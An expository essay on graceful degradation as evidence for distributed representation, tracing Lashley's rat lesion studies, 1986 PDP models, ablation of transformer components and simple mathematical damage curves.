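# Graceful degradation as evidence of distributed representation, from Lashley's rats to transformers

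## What graceful degradation was taken to show

Graceful degradation is the gradual, rather than sudden, loss of performance as a brain or machine suffers more damage. From the 1920s to the 1980s, many psychologists took it as a clue that the brain spreads knowledge over many parts instead of storing each fact in a separate place. Researchers now find a similar decline in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Some of these researchers take it instead as a sign that the network is a collection of many simple rules.

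Researchers usually show such a decline with a damage curve, which plots performance against the amount of the system removed. Damage to a brain is called a lesion, and modellers use the same word for damage to a model meant to imitate a brain. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a trained network to see what changes. An experimenter can choose parts at random (random damage) or pick those that seem to matter (targeted damage), and the two methods can give very different curves for the same system.

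### Eight items in eight units

The simplest system for naming eight people has eight on-off units, each connected to one name. When Ann appears, her unit comes on and produces "Ann". This is a local representation, in which each item has its own unit. If one unit is destroyed, the system can no longer name that person but still names the other seven perfectly. A loss confined to some items or tasks is called a selective deficit. If one damaged copy of the system can name Ben but not Ann, and another can name Ann but not Ben, the two together show a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have often treated as evidence that separate parts do separate jobs.

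The same eight units can also store the eight people as patterns of on and off. This is a distributed representation, because each person is a pattern over all the units and each unit takes part in the patterns of several people. The eight patterns can be chosen so that any two differ on exactly four units. When a name is read out, each unit adds one point to every name whose pattern agrees with the unit's present state and subtracts one point from every other name. In the intact system the right name scores 8 and every other name scores 0. With one unit destroyed, the right name scores 7 and any rival scores at most 1. With two gone the scores are 6 and at most 2, and with three gone they are 5 and at most 3. Up to this point the damage has reduced the margin for every person, but the right name still scores highest. Mistakes become possible only when four units are gone, because the right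 name can then tie with a rival.

The patterns alone do not provide this protection. Three on-off units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, enough to give each of the eight people a different pattern. That code is also distributed, but it has no spare units. If one unit is destroyed, each person becomes indistinguishable from one other person, and guessing between the two is right half the time. The eight-unit code has five more units than it needs to tell the eight people apart. This surplus is redundancy, which means having more parts able to do a job than the job requires, whether the extra parts are copies or do the job in different ways. A local store can also have redundancy, with two units for each person.

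The plain local store also degrades gradually as it is damaged. Performance averaged over the eight people drops by an eighth with each unit lost. With eight thousand people in eight thousand units, the steps would be too small to distinguish from a smooth decline.

### Overload, bad data and damage

Engineers were already using "graceful degradation" for computers that keep working at reduced capacity after parts fail. In psychology, the phrase started out as a claim about overload rather than damage. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow, writing about attention in 1975, used it to describe how people with too much to do at once tend to get worse gradually, whereas a badly designed program would simply fail. Their paper is better known for a distinction, set out in the course handout *Resource Allocation Theory*, between resource-limited processes, which improve with more resources, and data-limited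 processes, which improve only with better data. A process that is losing resources can get worse gradually only if it always has some answer ready, so Norman and Bobrow proposed that mental processes make their output available continuously.

The vision scientist David Marr treated graceful degradation as a rule for designing programs to cope with degraded data. Marr (1975) set out four principles for complex symbolic systems in *Early Processing of Visual Information*, and the version published as a journal article in 1976 included graceful degradation among them. The rule was that poor data should still yield at least some of the answer. For instance, a program should be able to compute a rough three-dimensional description of a drawing from a rough two-dimensional one. The rule does not require knowledge to be spread out, an idea Marr disliked. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that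 the brain became "a kind of thinking porridge" under Karl Lashley's principle of mass action, which holds that impairment depends on how much cortex a lesion destroys.

In the study of the mind, "graceful degradation" came to refer mainly to the effects of damage to the hardware itself with the arrival of parallel distributed processing (PDP). David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues gave this name to models, also called connectionist, in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another and the strengths of the connections hold the knowledge. Three of the opening chapters of their 1986 book contain different claims about damage.

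McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, use "graceful degradation" as a heading in their account of a model that stores the members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person has one unit, with two-way connections to units for his name, age, gang and other properties. Activating the units for "Shark" and "in his twenties" excites the unit for Ken, which excites the unit for his name. If the cue contains a mistake, the network still retrieves the right person unless the mistake makes the cue fit someone else better. Here it is the retrieval cue that is degraded. McClelland and colleagues point out that the storage is local. If Ken's unit were removed, activity would have no direct route from his properties to his name.

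Their brief claim about damage comes some pages later and concerns a different model, in which four units for the sight of a rose connect to four units for its smell. Each sight unit is at +1 or −1, and each of the sixteen connections has a strength of +0.25 or −0.25. Each smell unit adds up what it receives. Its four inputs all have the correct sign, so together they bring it to the full strength of 4 × 0.25 = 1. If one sight unit is set to zero, every smell unit still has the correct sign, at three quarters of the strength. McClelland and colleagues add that removing whole units or random sets of connections has similar effects. They conclude, without giving measurements, that retrieval degrades gracefully under damage as well as under poor input.

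The arithmetic supports them for small losses. The same sixteen connections can also store the sight and smell of a steak if one adds the steak's connection strengths to the rose's. In the intact model the two memories do not interfere. After the loss of one sight unit, the steak's contributions no longer cancel exactly, and the sight of the rose produces the rose's smell at 0.75 strength along with the steak's smell (or its opposite) at 0.25. The rose's smell is still the stronger of the two, but after the loss of two units it may not be, depending on which two.

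*Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, reports the effect of removing units from a trained network. The network learned to map 20 three-letter words to arbitrary sets of meaning features through 20 intermediate units, each used for many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than causing the complete loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. These results are good evidence that the words shared units, but weak evidence that performance declines smoothly with damage, because removing one unit in 20 doesn't show what happens as more are removed.

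Hinton and colleagues also describe a distributed scheme that would tolerate damage badly. In this scheme, a meaning feature comes on only if every active intermediate unit supports it, so one missing connection keeps a correct feature off. They suggest lowering the threshold, which allows some false features, and adding more intermediate units to screen those out. The scheme is distributed with or without these changes, so its tolerance comes from the lower threshold and the extra units.

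They name the recovery of words left out of retraining, rather than smooth decline, as a "qualitative signature" of distributed representation. They added noise to the connections until performance fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. Performance on the omitted words improved too. Every connection helps to encode many words, so retraining on some words removes noise that was harming the others. A scheme with a separate unit for each word would not show this recovery.

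Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) applied the idea to the brain most directly, in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They concluded from studies of brain damage that no single neuron is essential to any particular cognitive process, and that performance deteriorates gradually as more neurons in a region die, with no critical point. They cited Alzheimer's disease as an example, described the brain as highly redundant, and called graceful degradation a natural characteristic of PDP models. They contrasted this with serial computer programs, where one broken instruction does no harm until some process needs it, and then that process fails outright. The contrast is a little less stark than they seem to have intended, because programs that never use the instruction would run as before, and a score averaged over many programs would show a partial loss.

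Their claim is limited in scope. Rumelhart and McClelland allow that fairly small regions of the brain may have specific roles, and Hinton and colleagues place distributed representations inside specialised modules, so a large lesion that removes a whole module could still cause a selective deficit. The argument also shows only that PDP models resemble brains in degrading gracefully, which is far from showing that anything that declines smoothly must store its knowledge in a distributed way.

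### Transformers and the second reading

The newer dispute is mostly about transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer turns each word or other piece of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the input, and a block of neurons, which respond to features of the list at their own position. Each head and neuron adds its output to the list rather than overwriting it, so the final list is the sum of the starting values and the outputs of every head and neuron in every layer. To ablate a head or neuron, researchers replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and leave the rest of the sum alone. Later layers then work from the altered sum, so their outputs can change too. When those changes offset the loss without retraining,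 the effect is called self-repair.

Researchers disagree about what kind of mechanism these contributions form. Some think a network trained to predict the moves of a board game can learn a world model, an internal representation of the game's state and rules, such as where the pieces stand and what a move changes, which it uses to produce its answers. Others think the network learns a heuristic ensemble, or bag of heuristics, which consists of many simple rules, each valid for some inputs, whose outputs add together. Much of the evidence for ensembles comes from work on arithmetic and the board game Othello.

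Ablation seems relevant because removing a rule that covers few inputs should make few answers wrong, whereas removing part of a single, tightly integrated mechanism should break it. The second expectation is doubtful, because a world model that many neurons encode redundantly should survive the loss of some of them, much as the eight-unit code did.

The two readings may also be less opposed than they sound. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that one could think of a distributed memory as a very large set of plausible inference rules, with each connection standing for a small inference from one feature of an item to another. On that description, a network can be both distributed and made of many rules. It would also have a world model if it used many small rules to work out where the pieces on a board are and then chose its move from the result.

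### Three statements to keep apart

Discussions of damage tend to run these together:

- Distributed systems degrade smoothly.
- Systems that degrade smoothly are distributed.
- Systems that degrade smoothly are heuristic ensembles.

The 1986 chapters support the claim that distributed systems degrade smoothly. Given enough redundancy, that is probably true in general, though the three-unit code is an exception. But smooth decline does not imply distribution. A purely local store that represents eight thousand people with one dedicated unit each also gives a smooth average curve as units fail. Smooth decline does not imply a heuristic ensemble either. If a system averages the answers of a hundred noisy copies of one exact calculation, its accuracy falls gradually as copies fail, even though it uses only one rule.

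An observation can still favour a hypothesis without proving it. How strongly a smooth damage curve does so depends on its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. If distributed systems nearly always decline smoothly, but large local stores do so nearly as often, this ratio is close to one and the curve is only weak evidence for distribution over local storage. It would still count against a design that predicts collapse, such as a long chain of steps with no backups. For both a rat's cortex and a transformer, we therefore need to establish which designs a smooth curve rules out and what other measurements would distinguish the rest.

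## Lesion experiments on rats

The best-known damage curves in psychology come from Karl Lashley's operations on rats, but the ideas he drew from them were a century old. In 1824 Pierre Flourens, a French physiologist who cut away parts of animals' brains, argued that sensation, perception and will are all located in the same place in the cerebral hemispheres, and that the hemispheres can recover their functions if the surgeon has not removed too much. The history *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* credits him with first stating both principles that Lashley later made famous.

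By 1900 opinion had swung toward the view that different parts of the brain had different functions, because neurologists had found regions of the cortex (the outer layer of the hemispheres) that dealt with speech, movement, sight and hearing. Shepherd Ivory Franz, an American psychologist, doubted that learned habits were also tied to particular regions. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, Franz trained cats to escape from a box and then destroyed parts of their cortex. Damage at the front made them lose the habit, but some relearned it quickly, so other tissue must have been able to support it.

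Lashley began working with Franz in 1915. Lashley had trained with John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who held that learning a response means forming a particular set of connections. According to Thompson's *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, Lashley inferred that these connections must be somewhere in the cortex, and that surgically removing that part should remove the habit. He called the stored change the engram, or memory trace, and spent three decades looking for it.

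### Lashley's method

For his 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, Lashley gave rats two kinds of test. In the retention test, the rat learned a maze with eight blind alleys (his "maze III") before surgery, running it five times a day until it made ten runs in a row without an error. After ten days' rest, Lashley retrained it to the same standard to see how much an uninjured rat forgets. He then destroyed part of its cortex, waited another ten days and retrained it again, for up to 150 trials. The errors in this last stage measured its loss of memory. In the learning test, the rat first ran the maze after surgery, so its errors measured how well it could still learn.

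After the tests, Lashley cut each brain into slices, traced the damage onto a standard diagram of the cortex and measured it as a percentage of the whole. In the learning test with a maze of eight blind alleys, the correlation between the size of the lesion and the number of errors was 0.86, on a scale where 1 means that bigger lesions always went with more errors and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.65 for a maze with three blind alleys and 0.30 for a maze with one. In the retention tests, it was 0.51 for the maze with eight and zero for the maze with one. The lesion's location seemed to make no difference.

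Lashley called the effect of lesion size mass action, a principle Marr later complained about. He called the unimportance of lesion location equipotentiality, meaning that, for some functions, any part of an area can do the work of any other part. In a 1930 paper reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology, he argued that the theories of localised functions and conditioned reflexes both require small areas or single cells to specialise in particular jobs, and that the evidence probably refuted both.

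### A larger sample and a fitted curve

Lashley knew that the 1929 samples were small, so he and Wiley repeated the learning test with 127 operated rats and 60 uninjured ones in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933). They built one long maze with 16 blind alleys and doors that could shorten it to 12, 8 or 4. The four versions, numbered I to IV from shortest to longest, shared a plan in which the correct route turned alternately left and right. Each rat learned one version and then maze V, a separate maze with eight blind alleys, which gave the experimenters one task that nearly every animal had done.

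Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors, and whoever reconstructed the brains had not seen the training records. As far as possible, the trainers didn't know about the surgery either, though Lashley and Wiley admit that rats with extensive lesions were easy to recognize. Training ended after ten perfect runs in a row or, failing that, after 150 trials (100 on maze V).

On average the operated rats had lost 20 to 25% of their cortex, and they made 7 to 17 times as many errors as the uninjured rats, depending on the group and the maze. For maze V, Lashley and Wiley fitted the equation

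E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 × L)

where E is the number of errors, L is the percentage of cortex destroyed and e is about 2.718. Errors double whenever 0.0698 × L grows by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which takes 9.9 points of cortex. The equation gives 38 errors for an intact rat, 77 after a lesion of 10%, 155 after 20%, 312 after 30% and 626 after 40%. The averages that Lashley and Wiley observed follow it reasonably well, although they lie about a third above it for lesions of 10 to 29%.

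| Cortex destroyed | Average errors on maze V | Fitted curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 38 |
| Under 10% | 53 | 54 |
| 10–19% | 143 | 109 |
| 20–29% | 293 | 220 |
| 30–39% | 449 | 442 |
| 40–49% | 964 | 888 |

Earlier experiments had suggested that lesions did little harm below a critical size, somewhere between 15 and 20% of the cortex. Lashley and Wiley found no such threshold. Across their mazes, even rats with lesions covering less than 10% of the cortex made about one and a half times as many errors while learning as uninjured rats did.

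The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had already fitted a different equation to Lashley's 1929 data for the eight-alley maze, in which learning efficiency is proportional to the sixth power of the cortex that remains. A rat with 90% of its cortex would have 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its normal efficiency, and a rat with half its cortex would have 0.5⁶, or under 2%. If errors are inversely proportional to efficiency, lesions of 10, 20 and 30% multiply errors by 1.9, 3.8 and 8.5 under Thurstone's equation, and by 2.0, 4.0 and 8.1 under the 1933 equation. The two equations differ substantially only for large lesions (at 50% the factors are 64 and 33), where Lashley and Wiley had very few rats, so they were right to say that the exact form of the curve had no significance yet.

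They concluded that learning ability falls at an accelerating rate as lesions grow, but this depends on how ability is scored. Errors on the fitted curve rise faster and faster, while efficiency, taken as the inverse of errors, halves with every additional 10 percentage points of cortex destroyed. The first 10 points remove half of the rat's original efficiency, the next 10 a quarter and the next 10 an eighth, so the losses get smaller. The decline is continuous on either score, which is what matters for graceful degradation. Its shape is a poor guide to how the cortex works unless there is some reason to prefer one score.

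The curve is also less reliable at the top than at the bottom. Forty-seven of the operated rats were still making mistakes on maze V when training stopped, so their error totals are too low, though probably only modestly, since most errors came early in training. Lashley and Wiley also excluded a few rats that stopped moving in the maze and never reached the food even after 12 to 18 hours, and these tended to have large lesions. Ending training early and excluding these rats both probably make the effects of severe damage look milder than they were.

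All 127 rats learned their mazes after surgery, and maze V was the second maze each had learned, so the curve describes how well a damaged brain learns something new. Hinton and colleagues instead removed units from a network that had already learned its words and tested it without retraining. For studying how a brain stores an existing memory, Lashley's retention tests are the closer comparison, but he had less data from them and the correlations were lower.

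### Rats 104 and 105

Lashley and Wiley printed every animal's record, and the records look much less orderly than the curve. Rat 104 lost 19.9% of its cortex and made 6,011 errors on maze IV, the longest maze. Rat 105 lost 21.3% and made 389. On maze V, where uninjured rats averaged 33 errors, rat 104 made 468 and rat 105 made 9.

This pair is an extreme case, but scores varied widely throughout. The 37 rats with lesions of 20 to 29% averaged 293 errors on maze V, and their individual scores ranged from 9 to 1,192. Three of them made fewer errors than the average uninjured rat.

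A few very bad scores can pull an average a long way. The records for maze IV give the following figures when the rats are in order of lesion size:

| Cortex destroyed | Number of rats | Average errors on maze IV | Errors of the middle rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 121 | 87 |
| Under 10% | 4 | 203 | 161 |
| 10–19% | 7 | 1,155 | 285 |
| 20–29% | 14 | 1,119 | 512 |
| 30–39% | 4 | 1,467 | 1,345 |
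| 40–49% | 5 | 3,316 | 812 |

Rat 104 accounts for most of the jump at 10–19%. Without it, the other six rats average 346. The typical rat still got worse with larger lesions, at least up to 40%, so mass action was not an artifact of a few animals. But the rise is gentler and less regular for the typical rat than in the averages.

Lashley and Wiley classed the lesion of rat 104 as mainly in the visual area and that of rat 105 as mainly in the auditory area, which might explain the difference between the two rats. But location does not explain the difference between rats 17 and 18. Both had lesions classed as mainly in the motor area, of 19.6% and 20.7%, and both had learned maze I first, yet they made 30 and 648 errors on maze V. Lashley and Wiley comment that they could match almost every rat that did surprisingly well with another that had practically the same lesion and a poor record.

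Among operated rats, errors on the first maze correlated with errors on maze V at 0.84 to 0.92, compared with −0.18 to 0.49 among uninjured rats. The surgery had therefore created large differences between animals, which were too stable to be luck on the day. Lesion size accounted for these differences only in part, since its correlation with errors was lower, at 0.57 to 0.80. Lashley and Wiley offered two explanations for the lower correlation. The likelier one is that the percentage of cortex destroyed leaves out something important about a lesion. The other is that the curved relation between lesion size and errors lowered the correlation, but they had calculated their correlations from the rats' ranks, which a curve that always rises leaves unchanged.

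Lashley and Wiley considered three possibilities that their analysis might miss. The boundaries of cortical areas might vary from rat to rat, but Lashley had not found enough variation in his own anatomical work to support this. A rat might discover a general method for running mazes, which was possible but hard to reconcile with what was known about maze learning. Or different rats might rely on different parts of the cortex. They thought this last idea lacked direct evidence, though it would explain a good deal.

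Each rat had one final lesion and supplied one point for the curve, so the experiment did not track how any single rat declined as it lost more cortex. If every rat's ability collapsed suddenly at some critical amount of damage, and that amount differed between rats, the average over many rats would still rise smoothly, because each larger lesion would push a few more of them past their limit. The local store of eight thousand people gave a smooth average for a similar reason. The 1933 curve is therefore good evidence that no single critical size applied to all rats, but much weaker evidence that each rat's own ability degraded gracefully.

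### Tasks that did not follow mass action

Lashley did not believe that the brain works as an undifferentiated whole, though that view became attached to his name. Lashley and Wiley began their paper by collecting 22 earlier correlations between lesion size and performance. These fell into two clusters, with thirteen above 0.50, six below 0.10, and three in between. They argued that if mass action were a fluke of small samples, the correlations should have formed a single cluster around zero.

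Pattern vision was in the low cluster. Lashley had found no sign that larger lesions to the visual area impaired it more. Lashley and Wiley describe some functions as all-or-nothing, meaning that the animal either can or cannot perform the task, depending on the state of a particular area. A habit in which the rat had to operate two platforms also gave a low result. In 1920 Lashley had found that rats with lesions of 15 to 50%, wherever he placed them, learned this habit at the normal rate.

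A single task could even fall in both clusters. Lashley (1926), in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, an earlier paper in the same series, trained and operated on more than 150 rats to study a simple visual habit, entering a lit compartment for food and avoiding a dark one where they were punished. Among rats operated on before training, those with larger lesions in the visual area learned the habit no more slowly (a correlation of 0.08). Among rats trained before surgery, those that lost more of the area needed more retraining (0.72). Lashley worried that his expectations might have influenced the training, since he knew roughly how large each lesion was. His only check was that in five cases he had badly misjudged the size, and the rat's behaviour had matched the real lesion rather than his guess.

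Larger lesions in the same cortex led to steadily worse results on one measure but made no difference on another. No single curve therefore describes how a rat's brain responds to damage, and a smooth decline on mazes cannot by itself show how the brain stores everything else.

### Equal lesions in different places

Lashley and Wiley admitted that the 1929 case for equipotentiality was weak because the groups being compared had overlapping lesions. They selected 51 rats whose damage lay mostly in one of four areas and compared the four groups' errors on maze V. Lesions averaged about 16% of the cortex in each group.

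| Area damaged | Rats | Average errors on maze V | Correlation between lesion size and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 11 | 154 | 0.66 |
| Somesthetic (touch and body sense) | 14 | 173 | 0.58 |
| Visual | 13 | 157 | 0.36 |
| Auditory | 13 | 92 | 0.07 |
| None | 60 | 33 | – |

Damage to any of the areas impaired maze learning. Motor, somesthetic and visual lesions seemed to do about equal harm, while auditory lesions did less. Within the auditory group, the size of the lesion made almost no difference. Lashley and Wiley thought the auditory exception was probably real but statistically unreliable. They considered the data inconclusive on whether all parts of the cortex are exactly equivalent for maze learning.

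The agreement among the other three groups is weaker support than it looks, because scores varied widely within each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the motor and visual averages is about 170 errors either way, which is more than either average. This comparison could therefore have missed a difference even if one area mattered twice as much as another.

Lashley and Wiley also tried a method that used all the animals. They assumed that each percentage point of damage to an area added a fixed number of errors, and estimated that number for each area by fitting the records. The estimates were 7 errors for the motor area, 8 for the auditory, 18 for the somesthetic and 27 for the visual. But the method overestimated the errors of rats with small lesions and underestimated those of rats with large ones, as one would expect if the effect of damage isn't additive, so they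 set the estimates aside. That was reasonable, but such unequal estimates hardly support equipotentiality.

### Longer mazes

The 1929 results had also suggested that brain damage does more harm on complicated tasks. The difficulty of Lashley's mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys rose in the ratio 1:2.2:6.5 for uninjured rats and 1:3.5:20.6 for operated ones. Lashley and Wiley could not reproduce this. On their mazes with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys, errors rose in the ratio 1:3.0:3.9:5.5 for uninjured rats and 1:3.7:4.2:5.6 for operated ones. The operated rats did much worse on every maze, but lengthening the maze did not increase their relative disadvantage.

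The 1929 mazes had different layouts, whereas the 1933 mazes repeated one layout. In 1929 every rat learned all three mazes and started with the hardest, so its score on that maze also reflected the difficulty of getting used to mazes. The 1929 sample also had more rats with very large lesions. Lashley and Wiley suspected that either those rats or the differences in layout had produced the effect, but could not tell which. They limited their conclusion to tasks made harder by repeating similar elements.

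Later accounts often leave this out. W. W. Norton's chapter, for instance, says that large lesions had a much greater effect in difficult mazes, and cites only the 1929 experiments as evidence.

### Hunter's objection

Walter Hunter, a psychologist who also studied maze learning, offered a rival explanation in 1930. A rat in a maze can see, smell and touch its surroundings and feel its own movements. Each of these senses could have its own place in the cortex. A small lesion would then deprive the rat of all or part of one source of information, and a larger lesion would deprive it of several. Errors would increase with the size of the lesion even though every component of the habit was localised.

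This gives a smooth average. Suppose a rat uses five cues, each of which depends on its own fifth of the cortex. Over many rats with lesions in many places, the average amount of cue-handling cortex lost rises steadily with the size of the lesion. If the cues can also stand in for one another at most turnings, losing one does little harm but losing four does a lot, so errors accelerate as lesions get larger. The explanation also allows for differences between rats with the same lesion, because one rat may have come to depend on sight and another on touch.

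Hunter explained a smooth damage curve by proposing that the rat uses several separate means, each of which works on its own and covers part of the task. This is close to what the current argument about transformers calls a heuristic ensemble. Distributed storage was therefore never the only explanation, even for the data that made it popular. W. W. Norton's chapter adds another, local storage with redundancy, in which the brain keeps several copies of each memory in different places and a larger lesion destroys more of them.

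In 1931, Lashley replied that directly depriving rats of their senses hurt maze learning less than cortical lesions did. Blinding a rat, for example, slowed its learning less than damaging the visual area of its cortex. If the lesions hurt learning by depriving the rat of its senses, blinding it should have hurt at least as much. Lashley and Wiley relied on the same comparison when they doubted that different rats used different cues.

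The reply is strong against the simplest version of Hunter's theory, in which the visual area contributes only sight. A sharper test is to operate on rats that are already blind. On the simple theory, damage to the visual area should make no difference to them, because they have no sight to lose. Lashley reported in 1943 that blind rats lost a maze habit after such damage. *Radial maze performance in the rat following lesions* (1981) describes a similar result in a maze whose arms radiate from a central platform. Removing the visual areas of the cortex made rats far less accurate, even if they had no eyes.

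These results show that the visual areas contribute more to maze running than sight, but they do not show that all parts of the cortex are interchangeable. The additional function could also be localised. If the back of a rat's cortex helps it keep track of where it is, using whatever senses it has, damage there would impair a blind rat's maze running, while damage elsewhere might not. Hunter could therefore have been right that the habit had localised components, even if he was wrong about which ones.

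### The parietal cortex

For decades the retention data from maze III remained the standard example of equipotentiality. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reexamined Lashley's printed tables and lesion diagrams. Lashley had written that no rat lost much of the habit when less than 10% of its cortex was destroyed, and that serious loss was rare below 15%. Others had turned 15% into a rule of thumb, which Burton Rosner endorsed in 1953 after a replication in which the smallest lesion was 17.9%.

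Thomas compared each group's errors before and after surgery. Five rats with lesions of 9.7 to 11.0%, below the supposed minimum, did clearly worse after surgery. All five lesions lay entirely in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the cortex. He then divided the thirteen rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9% by lesion location. Errors increased significantly in the five rats with parieto-occipital damage and in the four with parietal damage that extended forwards or to the side. The remaining four had little or no damage in the parieto-occipital region and showed no significant change.

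Thomas found the same pattern in the rats that still remembered the maze well. Some had lost up to 31% of their cortex, but their lesions had largely missed the parietal region. Lashley had noticed this but dismissed it because many rats that lost the habit also had an intact parietal region. Thomas pointed out that those rats did not justify dismissing it, because the parietal region can matter more than the rest of the cortex even if damage elsewhere, perhaps when there is enough of it, can also destroy the habit.

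The groups were very small, and Thomas drew their boundaries after the data had been collected. The five rats with the smallest lesions, of 4.5 to 4.9%, had also lost tissue in the parieto-occipital region without measurable harm, so he accepted that the amount of damage still mattered. The reanalysis alone gave him good reason to run an experiment, which he then did.

Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, taught maze III to 22 rats using Lashley's procedure, with the lesion sites chosen in advance. Six rats had parietal lesions, six had lesions on the inner surface of the frontal cortex, five had lesions at its front tip, and five had an operation that removed no tissue. The parietal lesions, which covered 5 to 10% of the cortex, impaired memory for the maze, as did the lesions on the inner frontal surface. Lesions of similar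 size at the front tip did not. The impairments were small compared with those Lashley had seen after lesions above 15%, so this experiment is also consistent with an effect of lesion size.

Boyd and Thomas (1977), in *Posterior association cortex lesions in rats*, later found a double dissociation in the part of the cortex where equipotentiality should have been most likely to hold. Parietal lesions impaired maze running and the discrimination of complex patterns but not simple ones. Lesions in the neighbouring temporal cortex impaired the discrimination of simple patterns but not complex ones, and also impaired the learning of repeated reversals, in which the rewarded choice keeps changing. These results make it hard to argue that the parietal region is simply more important for everything.

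Lashley's results differ from Thomas's largely because they sampled the cortex differently. Lashley spread his lesions over the cortex and looked at the trend across all of them, which is close to measuring the effect of random damage. Thomas and Weir targeted particular regions. If some regions matter much more than others, average performance will still decline smoothly as scattered lesions get larger, because larger lesions are more likely to reach an important region and to destroy more of it. Smooth decline under scattered damage is therefore compatible with a habit that depends heavily on particular regions. A distributed system can also produce effects that look local, as Charles Wood later showed when he simulated Lashley's experiments in a network model.

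### The search for the engram

In 1950 Lashley reviewed 33 years of his work in "In Search of the Engram". He wrote that his experiments had shown a good deal about where the memory trace was not, but nothing directly about what it was. He sometimes felt that the necessary conclusion was "that learning is just not possible", though he conceded that it does sometimes occur. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), the paper's two main conclusions were that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex instead of having a precise location, and that they do not consist of isolated cortical connections linking an input to an output.

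As the phrase "within functional areas" shows, by 1950 Lashley was defending distribution inside a region, with differences between regions. Hinton and colleagues took a similar position when they placed distributed representations inside specialised modules.

A rat that can't perform a habit after surgery may still have the memory but be unable to use it. *Sparing of a brightness habit in rats following visual decortication* describes a later experiment in which rats learned to tell black from white and then had their visual cortex removed. Untreated rats behaved as though they had never learned the task, but rats given low doses of amphetamine recovered it much faster. The drug gave no such help to operated rats without earlier training, so the trained rats must have kept at least part of the memory and lost access to it. If the same was true of Lashley's rats, the amount of retraining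 they needed after surgery to the visual area may have reflected lost access more than lost memory.

Researchers have since overturned Lashley's pessimism about finding particular memory traces. In the 1980s Richard Thompson and his colleagues trained rabbits to blink at a tone by following it with a puff of air. A small lesion deep in the cerebellum abolished the learned blink, but the rabbits still blinked normally at the puff. The essential site for this simple habit was small and lay outside the cortex, the region Lashley had searched.

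Later evidence has supported Lashley's claim that memory is distributed more than it has supported the rest of his view. Neuroscientists can now label the cells that are active while a mouse learns to fear a place, and they find cells for a single memory in many regions of the brain. In 2012 a group led by Susumu Tonegawa made mice freeze in a harmless box by using light to reactivate labelled cells in the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex. This kind of memory is stored in particular cells, though there are many of them, spread over several regions.

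A 2009 experiment on mice shows why Lashley's lesions would have had trouble detecting a memory that depends on only some of a region's neurons. Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and their colleagues studied the amygdala, which mice need to learn fear. They raised the level of a protein called CREB in a small share of its neurons, which made those neurons more likely to help store a new memory. After the mice had learned to fear a sound, the researchers killed these neurons, and the mice no longer showed the fear. When they killed a similar share of neurons at random, the memory survived.

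## What mathematical models predict under damage

Lashley and his successors had to infer how a brain stores a habit from the effects of damaging it. With a mathematical model, researchers can instead choose the storage scheme, remove parts at random and calculate the damage curve.

### Four designs and their curves

The four designs below are deliberately simple. In each, damage silences a randomly chosen share d of the parts, and the system has no chance to relearn.

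A look-up table, like the local store for eight people, has one unit per item. An item survives if its unit does, which has probability 1 − d. Average accuracy is therefore also 1 − d, so the damage curve is a straight line even though each item disappears all at once.

Suppose instead that each item has three units, any one of which can produce the answer. The item is lost only if all three fail. If each unit fails independently with probability d, this happens with probability d³, so average accuracy is 1 − d³. Although the storage is still entirely local, losing the first 10% of the units removes only 0.1% of the items, and the losses then accelerate.

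A matrix memory stores all its memories in one grid of connections. Anderson (1972) described an early model in which the store is the sum of many memory traces. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, analysed one that links pairs of patterns. The version here has N input units and a set of output units, with a connection from every input to every output. Every unit has a value of +1 or −1. Storing a pair of patterns adds the product of each input's value and each output's value to the connection between them. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. After P pairs, each connection holds a sum of P products, so it takes part in every memory.

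To recall a pair, one sets the inputs to its input pattern. Each output unit multiplies every input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. Consider an output that should be at +1. Each surviving connection contributes +1 from the pair one wants, because the input value multiplies itself. It also contributes P − 1 leftover products from the other pairs, each +1 or −1 at random. With N(1 − d) inputs surviving, the wanted part of the total is N(1 − d). The leftovers, known as crosstalk, average zero and have a standard deviation of √((P − 1)N(1 − d)), because the variances of independent terms add up. The output is wrong only if crosstalk outweighs the wanted part, so

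accuracy per output bit = Φ(√(N(1 − d)/(P − 1)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. With 1,000 inputs and 101 random pairs, the square root is √10, or 3.16, in the intact memory, and Φ is 99.9%. With half the inputs gone it is √5, or 2.24, and Φ is still 98.7%. Removing half of the connections at random, rather than half of the inputs, has almost the same effect.

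The fourth design answers a yes-or-no question by a majority vote of M rules. Each rule is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If a correct vote counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, each vote has a mean of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The sum of the M(1 − d) surviving votes then has a mean of 0.2M(1 − d) and a variance of 0.96M(1 − d). The accuracy is about Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is Φ(√(M(1 − d)/24)) because 0.2²/0.96 = 1/24. With 240 rules, the quantity under the root is 10(1 − d), the same as in the matrix memory.

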